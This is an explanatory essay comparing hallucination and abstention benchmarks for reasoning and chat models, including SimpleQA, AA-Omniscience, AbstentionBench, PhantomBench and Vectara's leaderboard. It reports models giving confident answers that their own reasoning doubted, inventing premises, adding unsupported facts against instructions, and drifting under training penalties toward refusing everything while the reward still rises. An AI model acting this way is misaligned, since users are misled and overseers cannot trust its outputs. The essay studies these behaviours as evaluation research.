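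OpenAI's first reasoning models guessed less than its chat models, although that explanation alone would imply that they should guess more. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* suggests that o1-preview and o1-mini may use their reasoning to recognise when they don't know an answer. Reasoning models could therefore plausibly guess either more or less than chat models, and the result may depend on what else a developer rewards.

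### Two reasoning models that know about as much

The best illustration in this argument compares two small reasoning models from OpenAI, o4-mini and its successor gpt-5-thinking-mini, which the *Nature* paper calls GPT-5-mini. OpenAI published SimpleQA results for both in September 2025. Kalai and colleagues later ran the test again, once with the plain questions and once with an instruction never to abstain. All figures are percentages of all questions:

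| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | GPT-5-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| | o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| Later run, plain questions | GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| | o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| Later run, told never to abstain | GPT-5-mini | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| | o4-mini | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

The first comparison holds up across the two runs with plain questions. Accuracy moved by several points between them, but both times o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the other model and gave around three times as many wrong answers. On OpenAI's original figures, o4-mini would have the higher penalised score only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 0.04 points.

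The last two rows show why. When the instruction removed the option of declining, the two models gave nearly the same results, with GPT-5-mini slightly ahead on accuracy. The models therefore have about the same knowledge, and GPT-5-mini's lower error rate comes almost entirely from declining to answer.

It also mostly declined questions it would have gotten wrong. In the plain run, 43% of its answers were right. Telling it to guess added about 62 answers per 100 questions, and only about 6 of those were right, a success rate of 9%. (This assumes that the instruction didn't change its other answers, which can't be exactly true.) If the model had declined at random, its success rate would have been similar for both groups.

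Both models reason before they answer, yet their overall error rates differ by 49 points in one run and 56 in the other. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, the largest gap between a chat model and its reasoning counterpart is 27 points. On this measure, switching from one reasoning model to another can therefore matter more than switching from a chat model to a reasoning model. The 79% that The New York Times reported for o4-mini was a real result, but it mostly reflected how rarely that model said "I don't know".

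### Objections to penalties

One objection is that nobody knows the right penalty. Kalai and colleagues agree that inventing an acronym's expansion usually does less harm than misstating how many people a lift can carry. But they argue that a stated threshold can be fair without matching real-world harm. If each question includes its penalty, a model that judges its own confidence well can do best at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, a higher one favors cautious models over bold ones, so whoever sets it determines which model wins.

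But people who use chatbots hardly ever state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues concede. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests commercial systems that look up documents before answering, therefore doesn't tell the systems about its penalty, although Kalai and colleagues recommend stating it. The test deducts four points for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a required confidence of 80%, to measure how often the products, as sold, abstain. That design seems better for estimating what an ordinary user will encounter, while a stated penalty is better for finding out whether a model can adjust its caution when asked.

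It is doubtful that models can do that, at least small ones. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave questions from TriviaQA and a similar set to 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). The prompts stated the required confidence in Kalai and colleagues' wording. Raising it from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but they abstained 5.5 points less. Moon then added one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". At a required confidence of 75%, this line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line included, changing the threshold made almost no difference. Even with no scoring rule in the prompt, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

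Larger models do better. The four in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the stated penalty rose, and telling them about a one-point penalty raised all their scores, with Grok 4's rising from 2 to 22. But they still answered too often. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Moon's results are a reason for caution about any benchmark that reports how often models abstain, because the rate depends partly on the prompt. Training doesn't necessarily make the rate more stable. One model that Moon trained to follow confidence thresholds answered about 1% of questions when the required confidence was 75%, but over 93% when the prompt also asked it to reply in a few words. The rate also depends on how replies are judged. For one reasoning model, a language-model judge classed 20% of replies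 as abstentions, while a program that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence found 1%.

Penalising wrong answers during training can lead a model to stop answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning in which a wrong answer loses points and an abstention scores zero. If a model that answers everything would lose points on average, then under certain conditions it drifts towards refusing everything. Its average reward rises towards zero as this happens, so a developer watching the reward sees steady improvement while the model stops answering. This is an argument against careless use of penalties in training, but not against using them in grading, provided that the number of right answers is published next to the score.

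Grading answers as right, wrong or "I don't know" is crude. It leaves no room for "I would guess 1912", and it treats a date that is one year out the same as an invented person. Kalai and colleagues accept this but reply that three categories are still better than two. An alternative is to have models state their confidence and check how well it matches their results, as the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam does alongside its accuracy score. Kalai and colleagues object that this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that gave only false answers, each with a stated confidence of 0%, would get a perfect result.

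### AA-Omniscience

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, launched a benchmark built around these ideas. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One question is which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case.

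An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour GPT-5 and related models. The models get no documents or search tools. The prompt instructs the model to give just the answer, and to be clear if it doesn't know or needs more context, because that is better than a wrong answer. This encourages abstention, unlike SimpleQA's plain questions, but the prompt doesn't specify the penalty for a wrong answer.

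The judge is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it uses all four grades. If the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partly correct. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the penalised score with a one-point penalty. It runs from −100 to 100, and a score above zero means more right answers than wrong ones. The benchmark also reports accuracy and a "hallucination rate", which is the non-correct error rate.

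Only three of the 36 models scored above zero at launch: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The table shows two of them and two others that behave very differently. "High" is the reasoning level the testers set for GPT-5. The overall error rate, derived from the first two columns, is the non-correct error rate times the share of questions the model didn't get right. The index values marked "about" are accuracy minus the overall error rate.

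| Model | Accuracy | Non-correct error rate | Overall error rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

GPT-5's 81% is a share of the questions it failed to get right, while the 79% that o4-mini got on SimpleQA was apparently a share of all questions, though both were called a "hallucination rate". GPT-5 gave a false answer to about half of all the questions, not to four in five.

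The non-correct error rate is misleading in the other direction for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the lowest rate at launch but got only 16% of the questions right. Leaving partly correct answers aside, wrong answers made up about 58% of its attempts, against 56% for GPT-5 and 50% for Grok 4. Its rate was low because it answered less often, and the answers it gave were no more trustworthy than GPT-5's. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives Haiku's rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another, possibly because its shorter definition leaves partly correct answers out of the denominator.

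The results for Haiku and GPT-5 are close to the worked example. GPT-5 gave about 23 more right answers per 100 questions than Haiku and about 28 more wrong ones. The two would therefore tie if each wrong answer lost about 0.8 points, a penalty that makes answering worthwhile only above about 45% confidence. The index deducts a full point, which puts Haiku ahead. If it deducted half a point, GPT-5 would lead by roughly 14 to 5.

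In Jackson and colleagues' index, a model that refused every question would score zero and would have ranked fourth of the 36. They note that no real model came close to refusing everything. The most cautious, presumably Haiku, attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. They suggest that a later version could address the problem with the smaller, half-point penalty, under which a model that answered everything and got half right would score 25 instead of zero.

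Ranking silence fourth is defensible if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, because nearly all of these models would then have been more useful on these questions if they had said nothing. The developers had filtered the questions for difficulty, so this may not be true of the questions people usually ask.

The non-correct error rate has a worse version of this problem, because it gives no credit for correct answers. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny non-reasoning model. A model that small can't know many of the answers, so it must have declined nearly every question. Ranking chat and reasoning models by this rate alone would put a chat model first because it declined so often.

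### The same model with more and less reasoning

The launch ranking doesn't favour either reasoning models or ordinary chat models. For example, Llama 3.1 405B, an ordinary chat model from 2024, had a non-correct error rate of 51% and beat the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking on the index, but two of the three models that scored above zero, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, can reason at length. Comparing different companies' models also can't separate the effect of reasoning from the models' other differences.

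A better test would run one model at different reasoning settings and count all four grades each time, but there is little evidence of this kind. Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5 at its "minimal" reasoning setting also ranked in the top ten for accuracy and had a high non-correct error rate. GPT-5 therefore guessed a lot with either very little or a great deal of reasoning, which suggests that its tendency to guess didn't come mainly from writing a long chain of thought. In the September 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on the index at its "high" setting and 43 at the next one up. Both settings use a lot of reasoning, so comparing them reveals little about how the model would do with none.

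The FlagEval test ran DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning fully on and fully off. The model never abstained in either mode, so all of its non-correct responses were wrong answers. The FlagEval questions did not invite abstention as explicitly as AA-Omniscience's do, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning would change how often V3.1 declines when the prompt encourages it to.

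## Questions that have no correct answer

Every question in the FlagEval test had an answer, so DeepSeek-V3.1 wasn't obviously wrong to attempt them all. Some benchmarks use questions to which any definite answer is a mistake. Someone might ask how much prednisone to give a dog if the vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight, or ask when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, which is by Mark Twain. Other questions are about festivals or diseases that researchers made up.

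The choice of formula matters much less for questions that have no correct answer. No response can be correct or partly correct, so $c$ and $p$ are zero, and the overall error rate and the non-correct error rate both become $i/(i+a)$. Knowing more answers doesn't lower this rate, although knowledge can help a model spot a false premise. The rate is therefore a direct measure of over-answering, and a model that does well on ordinary question tests can do badly on it. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score, so most of these tests also include answerable questions.

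### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets into a test with six kinds of unanswerable question. Some questions have no known answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern facts that changed after the models' training data ended. Still others leave out necessary context, or don't make clear what the user means. The researchers created unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in problems from standard benchmarks.

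A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each response abstains. The main score is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The table pairs three reasoning models with chat models and gives averages across the datasets:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1-32B (reasoning) | 80% | 43% |
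| Llama 3.3 70B (chat) | 78% | 66% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B (reasoning) | 81% | 46% |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 75% | 69% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 80% | 66% |

The three reasoning models had the highest accuracy of the 20 models tested, but s1.1 tied for the lowest abstention recall and R1-Distill-Llama-70B's was nearly as low. In the first two pairs, the reasoning model was trained from the chat model listed above it, so these are cleaner comparisons than the R1 and V3 pair. Kirichenko and colleagues' headline result, that reasoning training reduces abstention by 24% on average, is the mean of the drops in these two pairs, 28 and 20 percentage points. It excludes o1, which abstained only 3 points less than GPT-4o.

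Both large drops came from fine-tuning on chains of thought. Evidence about reinforcement learning comes from Tülu 3, a series of Llama-based models whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training. The last stage was reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Kirichenko and colleagues report that it made abstention worse, but average recall fell only from 53% to 51% in the small model and from 67% to 66% in the large one.

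The judge disagreed with human annotators on 12% of a test sample, so judge error could explain o1's 3-point drop, though probably not the drops of 20 points or more. The sample contained only responses from two chat models, so it doesn't show how well the judge handles reasoning models.

One question asks how fast the top of a sliding ladder is falling when it is 3 metres above the ground, but doesn't give the ladder's length or the speed of its foot. In its chain of thought, s1.1 repeatedly identified the length as missing. It then tried 5 metres and several other lengths, worked backwards from the multiple-choice options, and answered $6\sqrt{2}$ metres per second without indicating any doubt. By default the judge reads only the final answer. When it also read the chain of thought, it found more abstentions but also flagged more responses to answerable questions.

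### DeepSeek-R1 and missing premises

AbstentionBench includes a distilled version of R1 but not R1 itself. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested the full model on four sets of unanswerable mathematics questions. A response counted as abstaining only if it identified the missing premise and either declined to answer or asked for the information. The figures are the percentages of questions on which each model abstained:

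| Questions | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas with undefined variables | 70.0 | 78.0 | 6.0 |
| Easy problems with another problem's question attached | 96.3 | 99.0 | 84.3 |
| School problems with one number removed | 46.9 | 55.7 | 16.5 |
| Competition problems with one premise removed | 15.4 | 30.8 | 3.8 |

R1 did far worse than GPT-4o on three of the four sets, but o1 did better than GPT-4o on all four. When asked only "What is the value of a?", R1 thought for several minutes and answered 2. Fan and colleagues didn't include V3, R1's chat counterpart, so their results don't show whether R1 over-answers more than V3 does.

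A judge found that R1's chains of thought showed suspicion that the question was unsolvable in 100% of the formula cases and 95.5% of the school problems. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models recognise unsolvable problems internally but fail to say so. However, suspicion is weaker than recognition, because a model trained to double-check its work might express the same doubt about a solvable problem, where it would be right to override it.

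R1 also sometimes makes up the question it answers. In examples from *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), researchers removed the goal from problems, and R1 made up a goal in the first paragraph of its chain of thought, then solved for it.

Later reasoning models do much better on at least one kind of impossible task. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) reports results on sliding-tile and logic puzzles, some of which have no solution. GPT-5.1 at its low reasoning setting got 94.5% of the unsolvable puzzles right, and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 got 85.0%. However, GPT-5.1 got only 38.5% of the solvable puzzles right, compared with 67.3% for DeepSeek, so part of its lead may come from calling difficult puzzles impossible. Reasoning models are also better suited to these puzzles than to questions with missing information, because careful working can prove that a puzzle has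 no solution.

### The "hallucination tax"

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models themselves so they could measure refusal before and after reinforcement learning. They started with about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unanswerable by deleting key information, making it vague, adding impossible conditions, referring to an object that wasn't in the problem, or removing the question. If no change seemed plausible, o3-mini could leave the problem alone.

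In one original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The average of the rest is $35\frac{7}{17}$, and the solver has to find the erased number. The answer is 7, from a list that runs from 1 to 69. Without the words "starting with 1", other lists also work. Given this version, a model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, which fits a list from 27 to 44.

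Two of the researchers checked 300 samples and judged about 87% of o3-mini's changes successful. Before discussing their differences, they agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that it can be hard to tell whether a competition problem is solvable. For testing, the researchers used 246 problems that people had verified, along with two existing sets of unanswerable questions. Every problem in the researchers' own set came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

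Ordinary reinforcement learning made all four models refuse less on all three test sets. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on human-written unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. The training problems all had answers, so refusing never earned a reward.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for refusing those. The table gives refusal rates after ordinary training, before the arrow, and after training with the 10% mix:

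| Model | Word problems | New competition problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% |

The three larger models went from almost never refusing to refusing most of the time. The smallest barely changed on mathematics and did not refuse reliably until the mix reached 30%. Accuracy fell by at most 5 points on GSM8K but by 3 to 10 points on a set of 40 harder competition problems. Mixes of 50% reduced accuracy more, for instance by about 10 points on average for Qwen2.5-7B.

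These results are good evidence that training without unanswerable problems can suppress refusal, and that the damage isn't permanent. Song and colleagues also say that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, citing a rise in refusal on factual questions that were nothing like the training problems. That claim is less well supported, because all the factual questions were unanswerable and all the answerable tests were mathematics or closely related. A model that had learned to refuse factual questions in general would have done just as well.

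Another training method rewards the chain of thought as well as the answer. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) penalised models for continuing to reason after they had worked out whether crucial information was missing. In four small reasoning models, this raised abstention performance by 14.7% on average and shortened chains of thought by 44%, while the models kept their ability to answer ordinary questions.

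### Things that do not exist

Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 terms and names for *PHANTOMBENCH*. For terms, their program replaces half the words in a real term with other words or with blends of two words. For example, "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry", where "entermolecule" is a blend of "enteric" and "macromolecule". For names, it attaches a specific word to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner". The program discards anything that appears in a collection of text with over 2 trillion tokens. A few real but very obscure terms or names may remain, but nobody has to write reference answers.

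The benchmark asks about each invention in several ways. One prompt asks whether it exists, while others ask what it means, when it originated or where it happened, and so take its existence for granted. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, doesn't count as abstaining. Saying that the thing doesn't exist counts as abstaining. These are the rates for invented terms:

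| Model | Does it exist? | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (chat) | 5.6% | 10.9% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Mistral 7B (chat) | 30.5% | 54.6% | 32.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B (chat) | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |

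Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more overall but are more likely to abstain when asked directly whether something exists. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fits this description well. At its low setting, it accepted 4.1% of the invented terms as real when asked directly, but when the question assumed the terms had a place, it described one for 72.7% of them. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has a similar gap, but Qwen 2.5 7B did better on every prompt, including the direct one.

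The comparison between reasoning and chat models is less convincing. Gemma 3 12B, a chat model, had the highest rates in the table, and the table doesn't compare either reasoning model with the chat model it came from. Chat models differ so much from each other that two reasoning models from different developers can't show much about reasoning in general. Some of the most cautious models also abstained more often on real, common things, so part of their success came from abstaining indiscriminately.

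GPT-OSS-20B's hallucination rates were lower at the medium reasoning setting than at the low setting for all four prompts, with both invented terms and invented names. But the rates cover only responses that reached a final answer, and at the medium setting many ran out of space first. On invented terms, the model finished 98% of its responses about existence, 80% about meaning, 51% about dates and 25% about places. At the high setting it finished so few that Jung and Gonen didn't report hallucination rates.

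Even if every unfinished response about meanings had ended in a hallucination, the medium setting's rate would have been about 53%, still slightly below the low setting's 55%. For places, the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 86%, depending on how the missing three quarters of responses would have ended. The improvement therefore holds for the meaning of invented terms but is uncertain for the other prompts. An unfinished response would not have given the user a false answer, but it would not have given a useful one either.

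An abstention can contain hallucinations too. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses counted as abstentions and found false or invented claims about related subjects in 11 of them. For example, a model might correctly say that it has never heard of a festival and then give wrong details about a real one with a similar name.

### When a model states an assumption and then answers

Suppose a model answers the ladder question like this: "The question doesn't give the ladder's length or the speed of its foot. If the ladder is 5 metres long and its foot slides away at 1 metre per second, the top falls at 4/3 metres per second." The model has answered a question it was supposed to decline, yet everything in the response is true.

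The tests grade such responses differently, and the grading rules can change even within one benchmark. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AbstentionBench's grading instructions but adds "making assumptions" to the behaviours that count as abstention.

| Test | How it would probably grade the ladder response |
|---|---|
| AbstentionBench | Abstention, because the final answer includes a clear caveat |
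| *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* | Abstention, because it states an assumption |
| Fan and colleagues | Not abstention, because it neither declines nor asks for the missing information |
| Song and colleagues | Not abstention, because only the exact reply "I don't know" counts |

PhantomBench's judge is similarly lenient, though the benchmark has no missing numbers. A model may guess what an invented term means from its parts, or answer about a real thing with a similar name, as long as it makes clear that it is doing so. Some studies apply different rules to the models they compare. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) required its newly trained model to give the exact reply "I don't know" on AbstentionBench, but used the benchmark's more lenient judge to grade the comparison model.

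A grader shouldn't count the ladder response as a hallucination. It presents the answer only as following from an assumption, which is correct, and the reader can see that the assumption came from the model. It would be different if the model wrote "the ladder is 5 metres long" as though the question had said so. OLMo 7B, a small chat model, made this kind of error on AbstentionBench. Given only that a counsellor was advising Betty and James, it wrote that the text said Betty wanted to major in computer science, which is plausible but unsupported by the text.

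An answer can state its assumption and still be a bad answer. In "Assuming your dog weighs 10 kilograms, give it 50 milligrams," the arithmetic is correct, but an owner in a hurry might read only the dose. Asking for the weight would be safer, so Fan and colleagues' stricter rule makes sense for questions like this. But the rule measures whether the model behaved well, which is different from whether it made something up.

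This distinction matters for reasoning models because their assumptions often appear in the chain of thought but not in the answer. s1.1 wrote at length that the ladder's length was missing, then answered with only a number. All of these rules rightly count that answer as a failure. A grader that counted conditional answers separately from refusals and unqualified answers would show how often this happens. PhantomBench comes closest, since it also sorts abstentions into five types, including guesses based on a term's parts and answers about a similar term.

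## Unsupported statements in summaries: the Vectara leaderboard and its judge

An article contains all the information a model needs to summarise it. Summarisation tests count anything the article doesn't support as a hallucination, even if it is true, so knowing a lot about the subject can raise a model's hallucination rate by giving it more to add. The best-known of these tests is a leaderboard that Vectara launched in 2023, which produced the 14.3% hallucination rate for R1 that helped start the dispute.

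### How the leaderboard works

The original version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* gave every model the same 1,000 short documents and asked for a concise summary of each that stuck to the text. Vectara's classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then scored each summary against its document from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (supported). The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, so a long summary with one unsupported word can count the same as one that is entirely invented.

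Some models refused to summarise some articles, because a single word could set off a content filter. Vectara reported refusals separately and calculated the rates from the 831 articles that every model summarised, so a refusal doesn't count for or against a model.

The articles came from sources such as CNN, the BBC and Wikipedia. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) report a median length of about 217 words, with a quarter of the articles at 42 words or fewer. They also point out that a model could avoid hallucinating by copying the article. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't mean that the summaries are good.

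Vectara sells hallucination detection, including HHEM, to businesses that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up documents and a model writes an answer from them. Its own model was fifth on the August 2025 leaderboard, with a hallucination rate of 0.9%. Vectara benefits if customers think that hallucination is common and that HHEM is good at catching it, so HHEM should be checked independently, although Vectara has no obvious reason to favour chat models over reasoning models.

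### Four early pairs

In early 2025 Vectara compared four reasoning models with chat models from the same companies. The last column is the 95% margin of error for the gap, calculated from the two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the number of articles $n = 831$:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

| Chat model → reasoning model | Hallucination rate, % | Gap, points | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
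| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9 → 14.3 | 10.4 | ±2.7 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 1.5 → 2.4 | 0.9 | ±1.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → its thinking version | 1.3 → 1.8 | 0.5 | ±1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B-Preview | 3.0 → 16.1 | 13.1 | ±2.8 |

The DeepSeek and Qwen gaps are far too large to be chance, but the OpenAI and Gemini gaps could easily be. GPT-4o's rate amounts to about 12 summaries and o1's to about 20, while the Gemini models' rates amount to about 11 and 15. The margins treat the two sets of summaries as independent. Since both models summarised the same articles, an article-by-article comparison might be somewhat more sensitive. All four gaps point the same way, but this would happen one time in eight if each gap were equally likely to point either way.

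Longer summaries have more room for mistakes, and QwQ's averaged 202 words, against 68 for Qwen2.5-32B. If every 68 words carried a 3% risk of a hallucination, a 202-word summary would carry a risk of about 9%, so length might explain a bit less than half of the gap between the two models' hallucination rates. Length can't explain R1's rate, because R1's summaries were shorter than V3's, at 77 words against 88.

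### When language models do the judging

The language-model judges in Vectara's first post on R1 followed the method of FACTS, a Google benchmark that tests whether a response is grounded in a document. These are the hallucination rates in percent under HHEM and under each pair of judges:

| Judge | V3 | R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 3.9 | 14.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.99 | 4.37 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
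| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.99 | 3.09 | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.69 | 3.89 | 1.89 | 1.39 |

Switching the judge changes the hallucination rate by at most two points for V3, GPT-4o and o1, but by ten points or more for R1. At least one in ten of R1's summaries must therefore contain something that HHEM classifies as a hallucination and the language-model judges don't.

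Vectara wrote that R1 hallucinated at significantly higher rates under every judge. R1's rate was higher each time, but with about 1,000 articles, none of the three gaps under the language models (1.1 to 1.4 points) exceeds its margin of error. The three results also aren't independent, because they use the same summaries and the pairs of judges overlap. The reversal between o1 and GPT-4o is just as uncertain. Under the language models, o1 leads by half a point, or about five summaries, with a margin of error of about one point. Neither judge's results are good evidence of a difference between those two models.

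The median HHEM scores were closer than the hallucination rates, at 0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3, so a typical R1 summary did about as well as a typical V3 summary. R1's scores were much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.23 against 0.06, and Vectara guessed that R1 wrote many more borderline summaries. One of the V3 figures must be wrong, though, because if 3.9% of its scores were below 0.5 and the mean was 0.92, the standard deviation would be at least 0.08. Vectara may have used a different cut-off at the time, or two versions of the classifier.

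### True statements that the article doesn't contain

One 13-word article in Vectara's second post on R1 consists of the title *Weekly Idol* and a sentence naming the show's two hosts. R1's summary described it as "a South Korean television show", which is true, but the article doesn't mention South Korea. Another article reports that police searching a warehouse near Ashbourne found plants in "an elaborate grow house", and R1 wrote that it was a cannabis grow house. A third gives case numbers for "the disease" as of 14 March, and R1 wrote COVID-19.

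Vectara calls these benign hallucinations. It took the category from FaithBench, a set of human-labeled summaries. A benign hallucination is absent from the source but supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic, so a reader would accept or even welcome it.

To find out how common these were, Vectara chose 50 articles at random from those on which HHEM had flagged one model's summary but not the other's. Five people then read both summaries of each article:

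| | Hallucinated | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 |
| V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 |

Vectara included only articles where HHEM had given the two models different verdicts, so the 92% for R1 and 38% for V3 don't show how often each model hallucinates across all its summaries. HHEM flagged R1 much more often, so most of the R1 summaries in the sample were bound to be ones it had flagged. These articles make up between 10% and 18% of the total, depending on how often HHEM flagged both summaries of the same article. The annotators saw nothing from the rest, where HHEM had passed both summaries or flagged both.

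The sample is better suited to explaining HHEM's gap than to estimating rates. An article affects the gap only when HHEM flags one model's summary and not the other's, so all of the 10.4 points come from articles like the 50 in the sample. On those, the annotators found 27 more hallucinated summaries from R1 than from V3, and 26 of the 27 were benign, so HHEM's gap seems to consist almost entirely of true or acceptable additions. But with only 50 pairs, the near tie in harmful errors (13 for R1 and 12 for V3) has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so R1 could still make noticeably more of them than V3 on these articles.

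Whether a true addition should count against a model depends on what the summary is for. One argument for counting it is that the prompt told the models to use only the passage. A model that adds "South Korean" hasn't followed that instruction, even if the detail is helpful. Readers also can't tell which statements came from the article. Someone who relied on R1's summary might write that, according to the report, a man was arrested at a cannabis farm, when the report mentioned only plants. A model that adds true details from memory can also add false ones. R1 can recall a lot about television shows and pandemics, but if a company gave it an internal contract or a patient's notes, the details it added would be much less likely to be right.

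On the other hand, it is true that *Weekly Idol* is South Korean. It is also hard to summarise 13 words without copying them or adding context, and a human editor might well have added the country. "Cannabis" is arguably not an addition, since a secret grow house with plants that interest the police already suggests it. Above all, most people take "hallucination rate" to mean how often a model makes false claims, and 14.3% is badly misleading if read that way.

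The strict count is right for a business that needs to trace every statement to a document, but it is nearly useless for finding out whether R1 makes more false statements than V3. Publishing the benign and non-benign rates separately would serve both purposes, but it would require a judge that can distinguish the two, which has proved difficult.

### R1's reasoning in V3's prompt

Vectara also tested whether R1's chain of thought was to blame. For each article it took the reasoning that R1 had written, put it into V3's prompt, and told V3 to use it to write a concise summary. In a separate run it added "Let's think step-by-step" to V3's prompt:

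| | Hallucination rate under HHEM |
|---|---|
| R1 | 14.3% |
| V3 | 3.9% |
| V3 with R1's reasoning | 3.3% |
| V3 told to think step by step | 1.5% |

Vectara wrote that both changes reduced V3's rate, but the fall from 3.9% to 3.3% is well within the margin of error. The fall to 1.5% is probably real. Most importantly, working from the same reasoning, V3 wrote flagged summaries less than a quarter as often as R1 did (3.3% against 14.3%). If the additions were already in R1's reasoning, V3 mostly left them out of its summaries.

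Vectara concluded that reasoning probably isn't the main cause of R1's hallucination rate. It hypothesizes that R1 is "overhelping", adding seemingly relevant facts even though the prompt forbids it, perhaps because of how DeepSeek trained it. The annotators' results fit this hypothesis well. Training on human preferences could also cause this behavior, since people tend to like some context. But V3 went through reinforcement learning too, and Vectara offers no direct evidence about the training.

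The experiment shows that R1's reasoning text isn't enough to make another model add unsupported statements. It leaves open whether the training that taught R1 to reason also changed how it writes its final answers. The experiment also didn't test R1 writing summaries without reasoning first, so we don't know whether R1 would still add unsupported statements in that case.

Semafor reported a similar view from Ofer Mendelevitch, then Vectara's head of developer relations. He blamed the fine-tuning, saying that a developer who trains a model for reasoning has to make sure it keeps its other capabilities. He thought DeepSeek hadn't done that so well and would probably fix it soon.

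### How good a judge is HHEM?

Vectara used the same 50 pairs to compare judges. HHEM agreed with the annotators on 88% of the R1 summaries and 70% of the V3 summaries. A language model asked only whether the summary contained hallucinations agreed on 14% for R1 and 63% for V3. When it was told to go through the summary sentence by sentence, its agreement rose to 78% for R1 and was 62% for V3. Vectara took these results as a good reason to use HHEM instead of a language model.

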